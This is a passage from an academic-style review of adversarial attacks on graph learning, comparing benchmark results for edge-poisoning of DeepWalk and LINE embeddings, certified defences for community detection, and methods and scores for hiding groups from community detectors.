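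The number of copies limits how many flips can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, $p$ is only 0.99931. At that value, the simple bound certifies 7 flips and the exact bound certifies 14, so the default settings can certify at most 14 flips on any graph. This maximum falls to 6 with $\beta = 0.8$ and to 2 with $\beta = 0.9$.

Jia and colleagues tested Louvain on emails within a research institution (1,005 nodes), co-authorships from DBLP (317,080 nodes) and products that Amazon customers often bought together (334,863 nodes). They usually tested two nodes at a time. More noise lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but it also made accuracy fall more slowly as the number of flips grew. Larger sets of nodes were harder to certify as staying together.

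In these experiments, the attacker could change only edges among 100 randomly chosen nodes. Some such restriction is unavoidable on large graphs, because the certificate covers only the pairs to which noise is applied, and applying it to every pair would add too many edges. Flipping 30% of all pairs in the DBLP graph, for example, would create about 15 billion edges, compared with the original 1.05 million.

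Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, object that smoothing "falls short in detection accuracy" because it treats the graph as a set of edges and adds random noise. They instead propose a defence without a proof. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave open how to get a partition from the votes, since majority answers can contradict each other. If 40% of copies group A with B only, 40% group B with C only and 20% group all three, the majority puts A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

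### From the theorems to real graphs

The block-model theorems assume that each group contains a fixed share of the nodes. A ring of 20 wallets among Polymarket's 1.26 million is far too small to fit that assumption, and a detector could mislabel the entire ring with almost no effect on the error that the theorems bound. Real graphs also have widely varying degrees and small dense patches that are unrelated to communities. Theorems that allow helpful changes cover extra edges inside a group, but not a dense patch that straddles two groups. Some of the algorithms also need the model's parameters. Liu and Moitra assume that the detector knows $a$, $b$, the number of groups and the share of corrupted nodes, or else tries many values and returns a list of candidate partitions.

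Size is another obstacle. The basic semidefinite program has one unknown for every pair of nodes, which is about 800 billion for Polymarket. A sum-of-squares program of degree 4 would need matrices with about 7.9 million rows even for Cora. Analysts mostly use Louvain, Leiden or DeepWalk, and none of the block-model theorems about false edges covers these methods. Smoothing does apply to Louvain, but it requires running Louvain once on each copy of the graph. At the speed that Blondel and colleagues reported for their web graph of 118 million nodes, 10,000 runs would take almost three years on one machine.

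## Benchmark experiments on poisoned embeddings

To measure the harm done by their edge flips, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on poisoned versions of Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, producing a 64-number vector for each node. They tested the vectors on node classification, using logistic regression to predict a paper's topic or a blog's political side. The attack uses no labels, so they treated the classification score as a proxy for the general quality of the vectors. They compared their flips with random flips and with flips chosen by two simple rules, one picking edges whose ends have high degrees and the other picking central edges.

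On PolBlogs, adding about 1,000 edges, or 6% of the graph's total, lowered classification performance by more than 23%. This is a large drop, since DeepWalk scores about 0.95 on the clean graph and guessing between the two political sides would score about 0.5. Removing edges from PolBlogs did much less damage. On Cora, the removals chosen by the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the best of the simple rules for picking edges. The simple rule that raised DeepWalk's loss most was picking edges between high-degree nodes, but it did not harm classification most, so a higher loss only roughly indicates how useful the embeddings remain.

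### Transfer to other methods

Bojchevski and Günnemann then trained other methods on the same poisoned graphs. They computed the removals once, against the DeepWalk surrogate. The table gives the change in F1, in percent, compared with the same method on the clean graph.

| Edges removed | DeepWalk, factorised matrix | DeepWalk, sampled walks | node2vec | Spectral embedding | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
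| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | −3.59 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | −5.22 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −2.33 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | −7.59 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | −9.68 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −8.61 |

DeepWalk with sampled walks lost about as much performance as the factorised version, so the theory's matrix shortcut does not seem to distort the attack much. The damage to node2vec was similar on Citeseer and somewhat smaller on Cora. Removing 500 central edges instead reduced node2vec's performance by at most about 1%. Label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and uses no vectors, lost up to 8.95% on Cora, more than DeepWalk.

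The results for the graph convolutional network (GCN) are erratic. On Cora, its performance fell more with 250 removals than with 500. Removing 250 central edges lowered it by 6.33%, nearly twice as much as the attack did, while removing 500 lowered it by 0.64%. Differences of a few points in the GCN column may be noise from training.

A poisoning attack can work even when its surrogate model does not resemble the target. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepWalk on versions of Cora in which three attacks had flipped up to 10% of the edges. Flips from Metattack, which uses node labels and the gradient of a GCN's classification loss, lowered DeepWalk's accuracy to 0.555. Bojchevski and Günnemann's flips, computed for DeepWalk itself, lowered it only to 0.628, so in this test knowing the labels helped the attacker more than knowing the embedding method.

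Sun and colleagues tested transfer on link prediction with 200 edge flips. Flips computed against DeepWalk transferred better than those computed against LINE. A variational graph autoencoder (a neural network that compresses the graph and reconstructs its edges) lost the least performance. On both graphs, added edges transferred better than deleted ones.

*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on weighted graphs, where the task was to predict link weights, such as the number of messages two students exchange. The attacker changes the weights of existing links but never adds or removes links. For each target link, the number of weights the attacker may change is half the total number of links at its two ends. The gradient of a surrogate model, a graph autoencoder, determines which weights to change and in which direction. On a network of 1,899 students, the correlation between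 the surrogate's predictions and the true weights fell from 0.52 to −0.22, or to −0.12 when the attacker could change only weights next to the target link.

Pu and colleagues then predicted link weights with DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN on the changed networks. On all four networks, all three methods made larger errors than after random changes or changes to links between nodes with many common neighbours. The networks are small (296 to 1,899 nodes), and the attacker knows the true weight of each target link. The results make it more plausible that attacks on neural networks carry over to random-walk embeddings, but they don't measure the effect of edge flips.

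### Attacks on single nodes and attackers with less access

Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried every node of Cora as a target, with a budget equal to the node's degree plus three. On average, 77.89% of the targets were misclassified, compared with 33.64% after random flips. Both rates probably include nodes that DeepWalk gets wrong without any attack, which made up about a fifth of Cora in Gupta and Chakraborty's tests.

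The budget is large for a single node. A paper with six edges gets nine edge flips, enough to replace four of its neighbours with papers on another topic, and a paper with 100 edges gets 103. The attack sometimes succeeded against high-degree nodes, where the simple baselines never did, but its budget grew with the degree.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks against supervised GNNs in more than 453,000 experiments, with a budget of one to five flips whatever the target's degree. Under attack, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. Most earlier studies had chosen targets by how confidently the model classified them, plus some random nodes. Ngo and colleagues argue that this leaves out high-degree nodes and makes attacks look stronger than they are. They did not test DeepWalk, but more neighbours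 also give a random walk more genuine evidence, so a fixed number of flips should matter less for high-degree nodes in DeepWalk too.

Bojchevski and Günnemann ran tests on Cora in which the attacker could not modify edges at between 10% and 50% of the nodes. The damage shrank as more nodes were restricted, but the attack still beat the baselines at 50%. At that level, the attacker can still add or remove any edge among the other 1,405 nodes, which covers about a quarter of all node pairs and is far more freedom than a small group of fake accounts would have. A more realistic test would give the attacker a few nodes and let it add or remove only edges that connect to at least one of them.

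### Link prediction

Sun and colleagues report the largest losses. They held out 15% of the edges as positive examples for testing and validation, and drew an equal number of unconnected pairs as negative examples. They trained DeepWalk and second-order LINE on the remaining graph, using a 128-dimensional vector for each node, and ranked the test pairs by the similarity of their vectors. The table gives the average precision without flips and with 300 flips.

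| Flips | DeepWalk, Cora | LINE, Cora | DeepWalk, Citeseer | LINE, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| Random additions | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| Chosen additions | 0.503 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| Random deletions | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Chosen deletions | 0.835 | 0.861 | 0.832 | 0.880 |

Random additions had almost no effect, but on Cora, 25 chosen additions lowered DeepWalk's score to 0.832, and 300 left it no better than guessing. LINE held up better in every case. On Citeseer, it did almost as well against chosen deletions as against random ones.

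Sun and colleagues list 2,708 edges for Cora, the same as its number of nodes, evidently by mistake. Zhang and colleagues list 5,278 edges for a Cora graph with as many nodes. By that count, 300 added edges equal 5.7% of the graph's edges, or 6.7% of those left after removing the test and validation examples. The misprinted count would give 11%.

The attacker in this experiment knows the test pairs and which of them are real edges. It may not flip those pairs directly, but it tries to lower the similarity of the true pairs and raise that of the false ones. With equal numbers of true and false pairs, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.5, so an attack that only destroyed information would lower the score to about 0.5. DeepWalk's score of 0.433 on Citeseer shows the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because it means that the poisoned vectors tended to rank false pairs above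 true ones.

An attacker who doesn't aim at the test pairs achieves much less. Gupta and Chakraborty removed 1,000 edges from Cora (12.5%) and measured link prediction with the factorised version of DeepWalk. Average precision fell from 0.95 to 0.89 with either their label-based attack, VIKING, or Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack, and to 0.90 with random removals. On synthetic graphs with planted communities, every kind of poisoning they tried improved link prediction with sampled-walk DeepWalk. The figures of Sun and colleagues therefore show the effect of attacks on chosen pairs, such as a product and the users it should reach, but are weak evidence about link prediction on the rest of the graph.

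An attacker targeting a single pair of nodes may not need an optimiser. To make two nodes look similar, the attack by Sun and colleagues mostly connected each node to the other's neighbours. A simple rule did about as well by connecting both targets to the nodes ranked highest by personalised PageRank, a random-walk measure of closeness to the target pair. When the attacker could not change edges at the two nodes, the attack connected the neighbours of one to the neighbours of the other. To make two nodes less similar in DeepWalk's embedding of Cora, random edges at the targets worked about as well as chosen ones and could lower the similarity by around 0.8.

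### Does adding or removing edges hurt more?

Sun and colleagues concluded that adding edges is more powerful than deleting them. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that removals had the stronger effect on link prediction, where their targeted attack lowered average precision on Cora by almost 10% with flips amounting to about 12.5% of the edges. In their classification tests on PolBlogs, however, additions did more damage.

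Gupta and Chakraborty provide the cleanest comparison because they applied several attacks to the same graph with the same embedding, task and budget. The table gives F1 scores for node classification on Cora, using sampled-walk DeepWalk and 1,000 flips.

| How the attacker chooses flips | Only additions | Only removals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| At random | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
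| Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack (no labels) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| VIKING (labels) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Adding edges did more damage than removing them with VIKING, but removing them did more with the label-free attack. Which works better therefore depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the papers' topics can connect papers on different topics, which gives the embedding false evidence about both. Random additions often do the same, because Cora has seven topics and most random pairs differ in topic. The label-free attack's additions did less damage than random ones (0.79 compared with 0.74), so on this graph its surrogate predicted poorly which added edges would do the most damage.

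Full knowledge of the labels isn't necessary, since VIKING remained effective when the attacker knew only a tenth of them.

The attacks also consider different candidate edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack can remove any edge except one reserved for each node, but it chooses additions from a random sample of about 0.5% of Cora's absent edges. If 300 particular additions were the most harmful, such a sample would contain only one or two of them. Sun and colleagues instead ranked all absent edges by their gradient. This difference may explain much of the disagreement on link prediction, since both attackers knew the target pairs. The rest could come from how the attacks scored flips or from the test sets, because Bojchevski and Günnemann used three false pairs for each true one.

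The damage also depends on the task and the graph. Removing a few edges leaves a typical blog in PolBlogs with many links, but a typical paper in Citeseer with few. However, VIKING did more damage by adding edges than by removing them on both graphs, so sparsity alone does not determine which is more harmful.

An attack that can choose freely between adding and removing edges won't necessarily do more damage than one limited to additions or removals. In Gupta and Chakraborty's tests on PolBlogs, 1,000 mixed flips from the label-free attack lowered factorised DeepWalk's score only from 0.95 to 0.94, even though Bojchevski and Günnemann had cut performance by more than 23% with additions alone. The surrogate's scores for additions and removals aren't directly comparable, as the theory showed, so the mixture may have consisted mostly of removals. Gupta and Chakraborty's plain additions may also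 be weaker than those Bojchevski and Günnemann got by adding too many edges and then removing some.

### Which edges the attacks choose

Bojchevski and Günnemann examined the 1,000 edges of Cora that their attack ranked highest. These edges joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and were about as central as the graph's other edges. Gupta and Chakraborty also found no pattern in degree or centrality among the edges VIKING selected on Cora and Citeseer. If harmful edges had an obvious pattern, an attacker could find them without any mathematics, and a defender could look for them.

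Sun and colleagues found that their attack mostly added edges between groups. They built a co-author network of 500 researchers in machine learning and data mining and 500 in security, in which only 3.6% of edges joined the two fields. Of the 40 additions that the attack ranked highest, 39 joined the two fields. About half of all absent edges in this network do so, and 40 random additions would therefore include about 21. The attack chose edges between fields much more often than random selection would, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with the existing edges would suggest.

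Deletions followed a related pattern. In one example, the target pair was a security researcher and a machine learning researcher, and the attacker could delete only edges that touched neither. The attack deleted five edges, and the two ranked highest lay on the shortest path between the researchers. One of those edges joined the two fields, as did one of the other three. The similarity between the researchers' vectors fell from 0.67 to 0.37.

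These findings are compatible because an edge between groups can join nodes of any degree, and neither Bojchevski and Günnemann nor Gupta and Chakraborty reported how many of their chosen edges joined different topics. The co-author case is also a single network with two clearly separated fields. A defender who treated edges between groups as suspicious would flag every genuine collaboration between the fields, more than 1,000 edges in this network.

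### Chosen and random damage

Random edge deletion provides a comparison for the damage done by poisoning. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced GRL-Safety, a benchmark of twelve methods that includes DeepWalk and node2vec. In the harshest missing-edge test, they randomly deleted half of all edges in four graphs and measured node classification accuracy. On average, DeepWalk lost 9.63 percentage points and node2vec 9.84. Most GNNs lost far less; the graph attention network GAT, for example, lost 1.51.

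The difference probably arises because the GNNs also receive a text description of each node, which remains intact when edges disappear, while DeepWalk and node2vec have only the edges. When Guo and colleagues added strong noise to the text features, some models that had performed well with missing edges did worse. UniGraph2, a model pretrained on graphs from several domains, lost 1.42 points with missing edges and 5.23 with noisy features.

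On Citeseer, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack lowered the F1 of sampled-walk DeepWalk by 11.47% by removing 13.6% of the edges. Guo and colleagues had to delete half of the edges at random for a similar loss. This suggests that a chosen removal does several times as much harm as a random one, but the ratio is rough because Guo and colleagues averaged over four graphs, only one of which was Citeseer, and the two studies used different versions of the data and different scores.

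The procedures also differ. Guo and colleagues trained each model on the clean graph, froze it and deleted edges only at test time, which makes the test closer to evasion than to poisoning. They can't have tested DeepWalk exactly this way, because deleting edges would not change its finished vectors, so at least the vectors must have been computed from the damaged graph. GRL-Safety also excludes attackers who adapt to the model, so a good score on it does not imply resistance to poisoning.

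Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. In Gupta and Chakraborty's experiments on Cora, removing 1,000 random edges left the F1 of sampled-walk DeepWalk unchanged at 0.80, while removing 1,000 chosen edges lowered it to 0.73. Random additions can do more harm. Adding 1,000 random edges lowered DeepWalk's F1 by seven points in the same experiments, although adding 300 had no effect on link prediction in tests by Sun and colleagues. An experiment that reports damage from added edges therefore needs a random baseline with the same budget and task.

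### Contrastive and pretrained models

Newer unsupervised methods usually train a GNN, so they use node features as well as edges. Attacks designed for random walks work poorly on some of them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising the budget of Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack from 1% to 10% of the edges did no further damage to the contrastive method GCA on Cora or Citeseer. On Citeseer, GCA's accuracy rose slightly, from 0.644 to 0.661, while it fell from 0.637 to 0.537 under Zhang and colleagues' own label-free attack.

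*EdgePruner* (2023) attributes the older attack's weakness to its reliance on random walks alone. The results on PolBlogs fit this explanation. PolBlogs has no node features, so Zhang and colleagues gave each blog random ones, and GCA's accuracy did fall steadily under the older attack, from 0.819 to 0.789. Without useful features, GCA depends on the edges much as DeepWalk does. DICE, a simpler method that needs the labels but otherwise flips edges at random, lowered accuracy on PolBlogs to 0.739, more than any of the optimised attacks.

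*Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (2025) compares more models, including the contrastive models GRACE and GCA. BGRL learns to predict a node's vector in one altered copy of the graph from its vector in another, and DGI matches node vectors to a summary of the whole graph. The table gives accuracy in percent at a perturbation rate of 0.2, the higher of two rates. GF-Attack is Chang and colleagues' method, which uses no labels.

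| Model | Clean | Random | DICE | GF-Attack | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 81.3 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 31.0 |
| GRACE | 83.3 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 55.3 |
| GCA | 83.7 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 49.3 |
| BGRL | 83.6 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| DGI | 82.3 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 63.9 |

Random changes lowered these models' scores by about a point, and GF-Attack lowered them by two to four points. Metattack lowered the unsupervised models' scores by 18 to 34 points and the supervised GCN's by 50. The unsupervised models may have done better partly because Metattack was designed for supervised GCNs. DGI's score improved under DICE, which is a reason not to read much into differences of one or two points.

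Pretraining on large collections of text or graphs may also help. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of turning text into node features with three kinds of GNN and tested the resulting 24 models against six edge-poisoning attacks. Models with language-model features lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simple word-based features, especially when the attacks changed many edges.

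A language model might have seen the benchmark papers and their topics during training, which would make the GNN look more robust than it is. Ma and colleagues therefore included a citation graph released after many of the language models, and found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness. They attribute the gain in robustness to features that carry more information about a node's label and surroundings. Attacks that changed both the edges and the text did more damage than attacks that changed only one. These GNNs are supervised, so only the findings about features are relevant to unsupervised embeddings.

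Graph foundation models are pretrained on several graphs and then adapted to a new one. *SA2GFM* (2025) presents one such model, designed for robustness, and tests it under targeted poisoning at three levels. In these tests by the model's own developers, it had a modest lead at the highest level on Wiki-CS, with 50.7% accuracy compared with 46.4% for the strongest competing model.

### What small citation graphs cannot show

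Cora and Citeseer are small enough for an attacker to score every edge and retrain the model hundreds of times, which isn't feasible on larger graphs. Ngo and colleagues tried their seven attacks on OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and 1.17 million edges. Only three of the attacks finished the full set of tests within the limit of 120 hours per run.

A deliberately naive baseline, which picks edges by the degrees and features of the nodes without gradients or a surrogate model, got a GCN to misclassify 38.7% of the targets after five edge flips per target and retraining. PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack built for large graphs, reached 39.3%, and SGA, the best attack, reached 58.7%. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on embeddings is hard to scale to large graphs because it needs nearly all of a graph's eigenvectors.

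A budget set as a percentage of edges also allows many more changes on a large graph. Sun and colleagues added 300 edges to Cora, which was 5.7% of its edges. The same percentage of OGB-arXiv would be about 66,000 edges, too many for a small group of accounts to add unnoticed. Experiments on small graphs can't show whether a few hundred well-chosen edges would measurably change the whole embedding of a large one. Results for attacks on one node or pair may carry over better if the target has few neighbours, because these attacks need only a local budget.

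Neighbours in citation graphs also usually share a label, which makes an edge between topics misleading. Ngo and colleagues included two graphs in which neighbours mostly have different labels, and the ranking of the attacks changed. Nettack, a widely used attack on single nodes, had an average rank of 1.64 among the seven attacks on the citation graphs but 5.48 on the other two. The naive baseline's average rank went from 6.27 to 2.33.

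Results also depend on the settings of the attacked model. When Ngo and colleagues tuned each model on validation data, as a real user would, one attack's misclassification rate against one GNN differed by an average of 15 percentage points from the rate with fixed settings. Tuning generally made models more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but it made some less vulnerable on PubMed, a larger citation graph. Sun and colleagues ran DeepWalk and LINE with default settings. LINE is known to be sensitive to tuning, so its apparent robustness on link prediction may partly depend on those defaults.

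## Benchmark experiments on hiding and breaking communities

Classification accuracy is a natural score for a poisoned embedding, but community detection has no equivalent because few graphs come with a true partition and the attacker may care about only one group. Researchers have therefore devised several scores, and the same attack can look strong on one and weak on another.

### Scoring a hidden group

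Waniek and colleagues measured two aspects of how a chosen group $T$ fares in the partition that the detector returns. Suppose the partition has $K$ communities, of which $K_T$ contain at least one member of the group. The first score measures how widely the members are spread:

$$\mu' = \frac{K_T - 1}{(K-1)\,\max_c |c \cap T|}$$

The maximum is the largest number of members found in any one community. The score is 0 if all members share a community and 1 if every member is in a different community and every community has a member. The second score measures how well the group is hidden in the crowd. It is the share of all outsiders who are in a community with at least one member:

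$$\mu'' = \frac{1}{n-|T|}\sum_{c\,:\,c\cap T\neq\emptyset} |c \setminus T|$$

(The formula that Waniek and colleagues printed sums over all communities, which always gives 1, so the sum must leave out the communities without members.) Their overall concealment score is the average of the two.

Fionda and Pirrò wanted a score that also falls if the group loses touch with itself. Let $s$ be the number of separate pieces the group forms when only edges between members count. Let $h$ be the share of a community's nodes that belong to the group, averaged over the communities that contain members. The deception score is

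$$\mathcal{H} = \left(1 - \frac{s-1}{|T|-1}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{K_T-1}{|T|} + 1 - h\right].$$

Studies of attacks on the whole partition mostly measure either the loss of modularity or the similarity (NMI or ARI) between the partitions before and after the attack.

The two-triangle example shows how far these scores can differ. Adding edges 1–6 and 1–4 and removing 1–2 moved node 1 to the other triangle's community. If {1, 2, 3} is the group to be hidden, the scores change as follows.

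| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, $\mu'$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Crowd, $\mu''$ | 0 | 1 |
| Concealment (average of the two) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Deception score, $\mathcal{H}$ | 0 | 0.35 |
| ARI with the original partition | 1 | 0.32 |
| Modularity of the returned partition | 0.357 | 0.125 |

The crowd score is at its maximum although nodes 2 and 3 are still in a community by themselves. This problem also occurs in large graphs. Suppose that 19 of a group's 20 members still form their own community, and the last has moved to a community that contains half of all outsiders. The crowd score is then 0.5 and the deception score about 0.27, but an investigator would still find 95% of the group in one community. This happens because both scores weight a community with one group member the same as a community with 19.

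The spread score has the opposite problem, because a small group can't score highly in a graph with many communities. If six members end up in six different communities out of 51, the score is only 5/50, or 0.1. Spread scores from different graphs are therefore not comparable.

### Modularity can rise when the partition gets worse

Many studies count an attack as successful if modularity falls. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, tested this assumption on an artificial graph of 200 nodes. Its five communities are cliques of 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10 nodes, joined in a chain by single edges. The team then rebuilt the graph with some communities merged or split.

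| Change | Modularity | ARI with the original partition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 1 |
| Merge the two largest | 0.075 | 0.512 |
| Split the smallest | 0.401 | 0.983 |
| Merge the two smallest | 0.430 | 0.983 |
| Split the largest | 0.728 | 0.688 |

Splitting the largest community divides 100 nodes that were together into two groups, yet raises modularity from 0.405 to 0.728. Judged only by loss of modularity, the attack would count as a failure. Fang and colleagues explain that modularity is higher when communities are similar in size, as well as when the boundaries between them are clear.

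This fits the rule that deleting edges inside a large enough community raises modularity. Here the largest community holds 75% of all edge ends. Even if the owner kept the old partition, its modularity on the changed graph would be 0.55.

The example proves that modularity can move in the wrong direction, but it is not a realistic attack, because splitting the largest clique removes about 2,500 of the graph's 6,629 edges. The new partition also still resembles the old one fairly closely (ARI 0.69), since the other four communities are intact. Fang and colleagues' own attack on real networks, described below, provides more relevant evidence. As its search found better attacks, the modularity of the resulting partitions went up and down without a clear trend.

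### Hiding by adding edges in an email network

The earliest of these experiments, in Nagaraja's *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection* (2010), used the email contacts of 1,133 people at a university. An eigenvector method that maximises modularity split them into two groups, and the smaller one, with 302 people, served as the community that wanted privacy. Its members could only add contacts, because cutting existing ones would disrupt their own communication. The score was the share of these members that the detector wrongly placed in the larger group.

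Adding 1,000 edges between random members and random outsiders hid only 20% of the community. Connecting the best-connected people on both sides hid at most about half. Mixed strategies worked much better:

- Edges from random members to the most central outsiders hid 78% of the community, at a cost of about 1% extra edges. The community has to know who the central outsiders are.
- Edges from the community's own most central members to random outsiders hid 80% for 2% extra edges and 93% for 10%. This requires only local knowledge.

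Nagaraja also considered an observer who sees only the contacts of the people under surveillance. By monitoring the 28% of people with the most email traffic, the observer could identify 58% of the community. After the community used the best strategy to add 1.7% more edges, the observer could identify only 12%.

The budgets are less certain than the results. Nagaraja equates 1% of the community's edges with 0.01 edges per member, but 1% of the edges is about 26, while 0.01 per member is only 3. Nagaraja may also have counted each edge twice, once in each direction. Nagaraja lists 10,903 relations for the network, while Waniek and colleagues later listed 5,451 edges for a university email network with the same number of people. If Nagaraja did count edges twice, 1% of the community's edges would be only 13.

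The experiment covers one network, one detection algorithm and one division into two groups. In some cases, adding more edges made the community easier to find again, and Nagaraja had no explanation for this. The community contains more than a quarter of the network. Nagaraja warned that the results may not carry over to much larger networks, where modularity methods merge groups anyway.

### DICE on covert and social networks

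Waniek and colleagues tested DICE, which randomly deletes edges inside the group and adds edges to nodes outside it, on a much wider range of graphs. They used the networks behind three terrorist attacks (New York in 2001, Bali in 2002 and Madrid in 2004), fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+ with 61 to 786 nodes, and several kinds of random graph. They attacked seven detection algorithms. In each test, they ran the algorithm on the original graph and chose the community of median size as the hiding group, so the group began fully exposed. They then applied DICE in rounds of four flips and reran the algorithm after each round.

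The total budget was large for such small groups. In the first version of the study, a community of 20 could make about 20 flips in total. According to the later supplement, the main tests ran one round per group member, which gives the same community 80 flips.

DICE hid the group to some degree in every setting, but its success depended heavily on the detector. On undirected networks, the hardest algorithm to deceive on average was Infomap, which looks for the partition that allows the shortest description of a random walk. Only two of the seven algorithms could run on directed networks, and Infomap was slightly easier to deceive than the other, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the edge that lies on the most shortest paths. Waniek and colleagues also tried a search algorithm from UCINET, a commercial program for network analysis. DICE deceived it easily, but the search algorithm was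 so slow that they could test it only on networks with a few tens of nodes.

The balance between deletions and additions made little difference. A member can end a friendship alone but needs the other person's consent to start one. If too few outsiders accept, the group can therefore delete more inside edges instead. Waniek and colleagues point out that these deletions sacrifice real relationships, whereas the new outside edges exist only for disguise.

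### Safeness and permanence

Fionda and Pirrò gave their hiding groups far smaller budgets, from one to four flips. They compared their modularity and safeness algorithms on seven real networks, including a karate club, a group of dolphins, American college football teams and the power grid of the western United States. They tested against nine standard detection algorithms, and each hiding group was a community chosen at random from the detector's output.

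The safeness algorithm generally got higher deception scores than the modularity algorithm, whose score sometimes fell as the budget grew because the extra flips cut members off from their own group. The deception score penalises this and safeness is designed to avoid it, so the comparison favours safeness. In the karate club, safeness scored 0.436 and modularity 0.307. The modularity algorithm had isolated one of the six members, which multiplied its score by 0.8. Without that penalty it would have scored 0.384, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the difference. Whether the penalty is fair depends on whether the group needs to stay connected through its members, as a cell of activists does and a ring of wallets under one owner doesn't.

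Groups that were smaller relative to the network were easier to hide with a fixed number of flips. On artificial graphs, the methods worked against more of the detectors when the largest communities were smaller.

On the power grid, a single flip chosen by the modularity algorithm was enough to hide the group from two detectors, Spinglass and label propagation. But both detectors make random choices, and Fionda and Pirrò took the hiding group from a single run on the original graph, so part of the apparent success could be ordinary variation between runs. Their averages over ten runs don't remove this problem unless the detectors are also run ten times on the unchanged graph.

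Mittal and colleagues reported that NEURAL, the permanence-based method, succeeded on seven real networks against six widely used detection algorithms. They also compared it with four other methods. Such comparisons can show that choosing flips greedily is useful, but not how close the chosen set comes to the best possible one.

### Attacks on the whole partition

Most attacks on the partition as a whole search among many sets of flips, because the attacker has no obvious starting point. Q-Attack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters candidate sets and keeps those that lower modularity most. The evolutionary perturbation attack (EPA) searches similarly but also considers how much the flips change the nodes' degrees. It can target one community or the whole partition. Both searches take a lot of computation, and Fang and colleagues note that Q-Attack has to start again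 whenever the attacker's budget changes.

Their own attack treats damage and cost as separate goals and searches for good solutions at every budget at once, looking for sets of flips for which no alternative is better on both. Damage is 1 minus the ARI between the new partition and the original one. Cost is the number of flips, up to 20% of the graph's edges. Every change is a swap that preserves every node's degree, such as removing the edges $a$–$c$ and $d$–$e$ and adding $c$–$d$ and $a$–$e$. Two variants are biased toward deleting edges inside communities and adding edges between them, as DICE does, and toward pairing high-degree nodes with low-degree ones.

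The three test networks are tiny. The karate club has 34 nodes and 78 edges, the dolphin network 62 and 159, and a co-authorship network 379 and 914. Fang and colleagues attacked Louvain, an older greedy method for maximising modularity, and label propagation, in which each node repeatedly adopts a label based on its neighbours' labels. They summarised each set of solutions by the area under the curve of damage against unspent budget, which equals the average damage over all budgets from zero to 20%. The table gives this area for the basic attack.

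| Network | Louvain | Greedy modularity | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Dolphins | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Co-authors | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

For Louvain on the karate club, the average ARI with the original partition was 0.46. The two variants changed these figures by less than 0.01, although Fang and colleagues present the variants as an improvement.

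Fang and colleagues' new attack did about as well as Q-Attack or better, even though Q-Attack could change degrees. The constraint on degrees therefore seems to weaken the attack only slightly on these graphs. But the comparison favours the new attack, because its search maximises the loss of ARI, the score they used to judge both attacks, while Q-Attack minimises modularity. A third attack, which uses a graph autoencoder to choose the flips, did much worse than Q-Attack.

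Label propagation looks by far the most vulnerable, but some of this may be an artefact of the search. With 30 candidates in each of 500 rounds, the search runs the detector about 15,000 times and keeps the candidates that produce the worst partitions. If a detector's results vary from run to run, the search will also keep some candidates whose partitions were bad only by chance.

### What counts as unnoticeable

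Most of these studies treat a change as unnoticeable if it involves few edges. Fang and colleagues object that even one flip can be conspicuous, for example if it removes a node's only edge. EPA takes changes in degree into account, and Fang and colleagues' attack leaves every node's degree unchanged.

Changes that keep every degree fixed can still be detected by checking other properties. In the two-triangle graph, removing 1–2 and 5–6 and adding 1–5 and 2–6 preserves all six degrees. It also breaks up the groups, because the partition {1, 3, 4, 5}, {2, 6} now has a modularity of 0.122, higher than the original partition's 0.071. But the number of triangles falls from two to zero, which an analyst who counts triangles would notice. An owner with an earlier copy of the graph could compare the two and list the changed edges.

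Keeping degrees fixed also makes the attack harder to carry out. A swap takes four flips, so a budget of 20% allows at most three swaps in the karate club. Each swap usually requires several people outside the hiding group to end some relationships and begin others. A group of colluding wallets could not arrange this on Polymarket, where nobody can delete a past trade. Fixed degrees make sense if the attacker controls the whole dataset, as a data supplier or an operator protecting its own network might. For a group that controls only its own edges, a limit on new outside edges per member would be more realistic.

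### Hiding from graph neural networks

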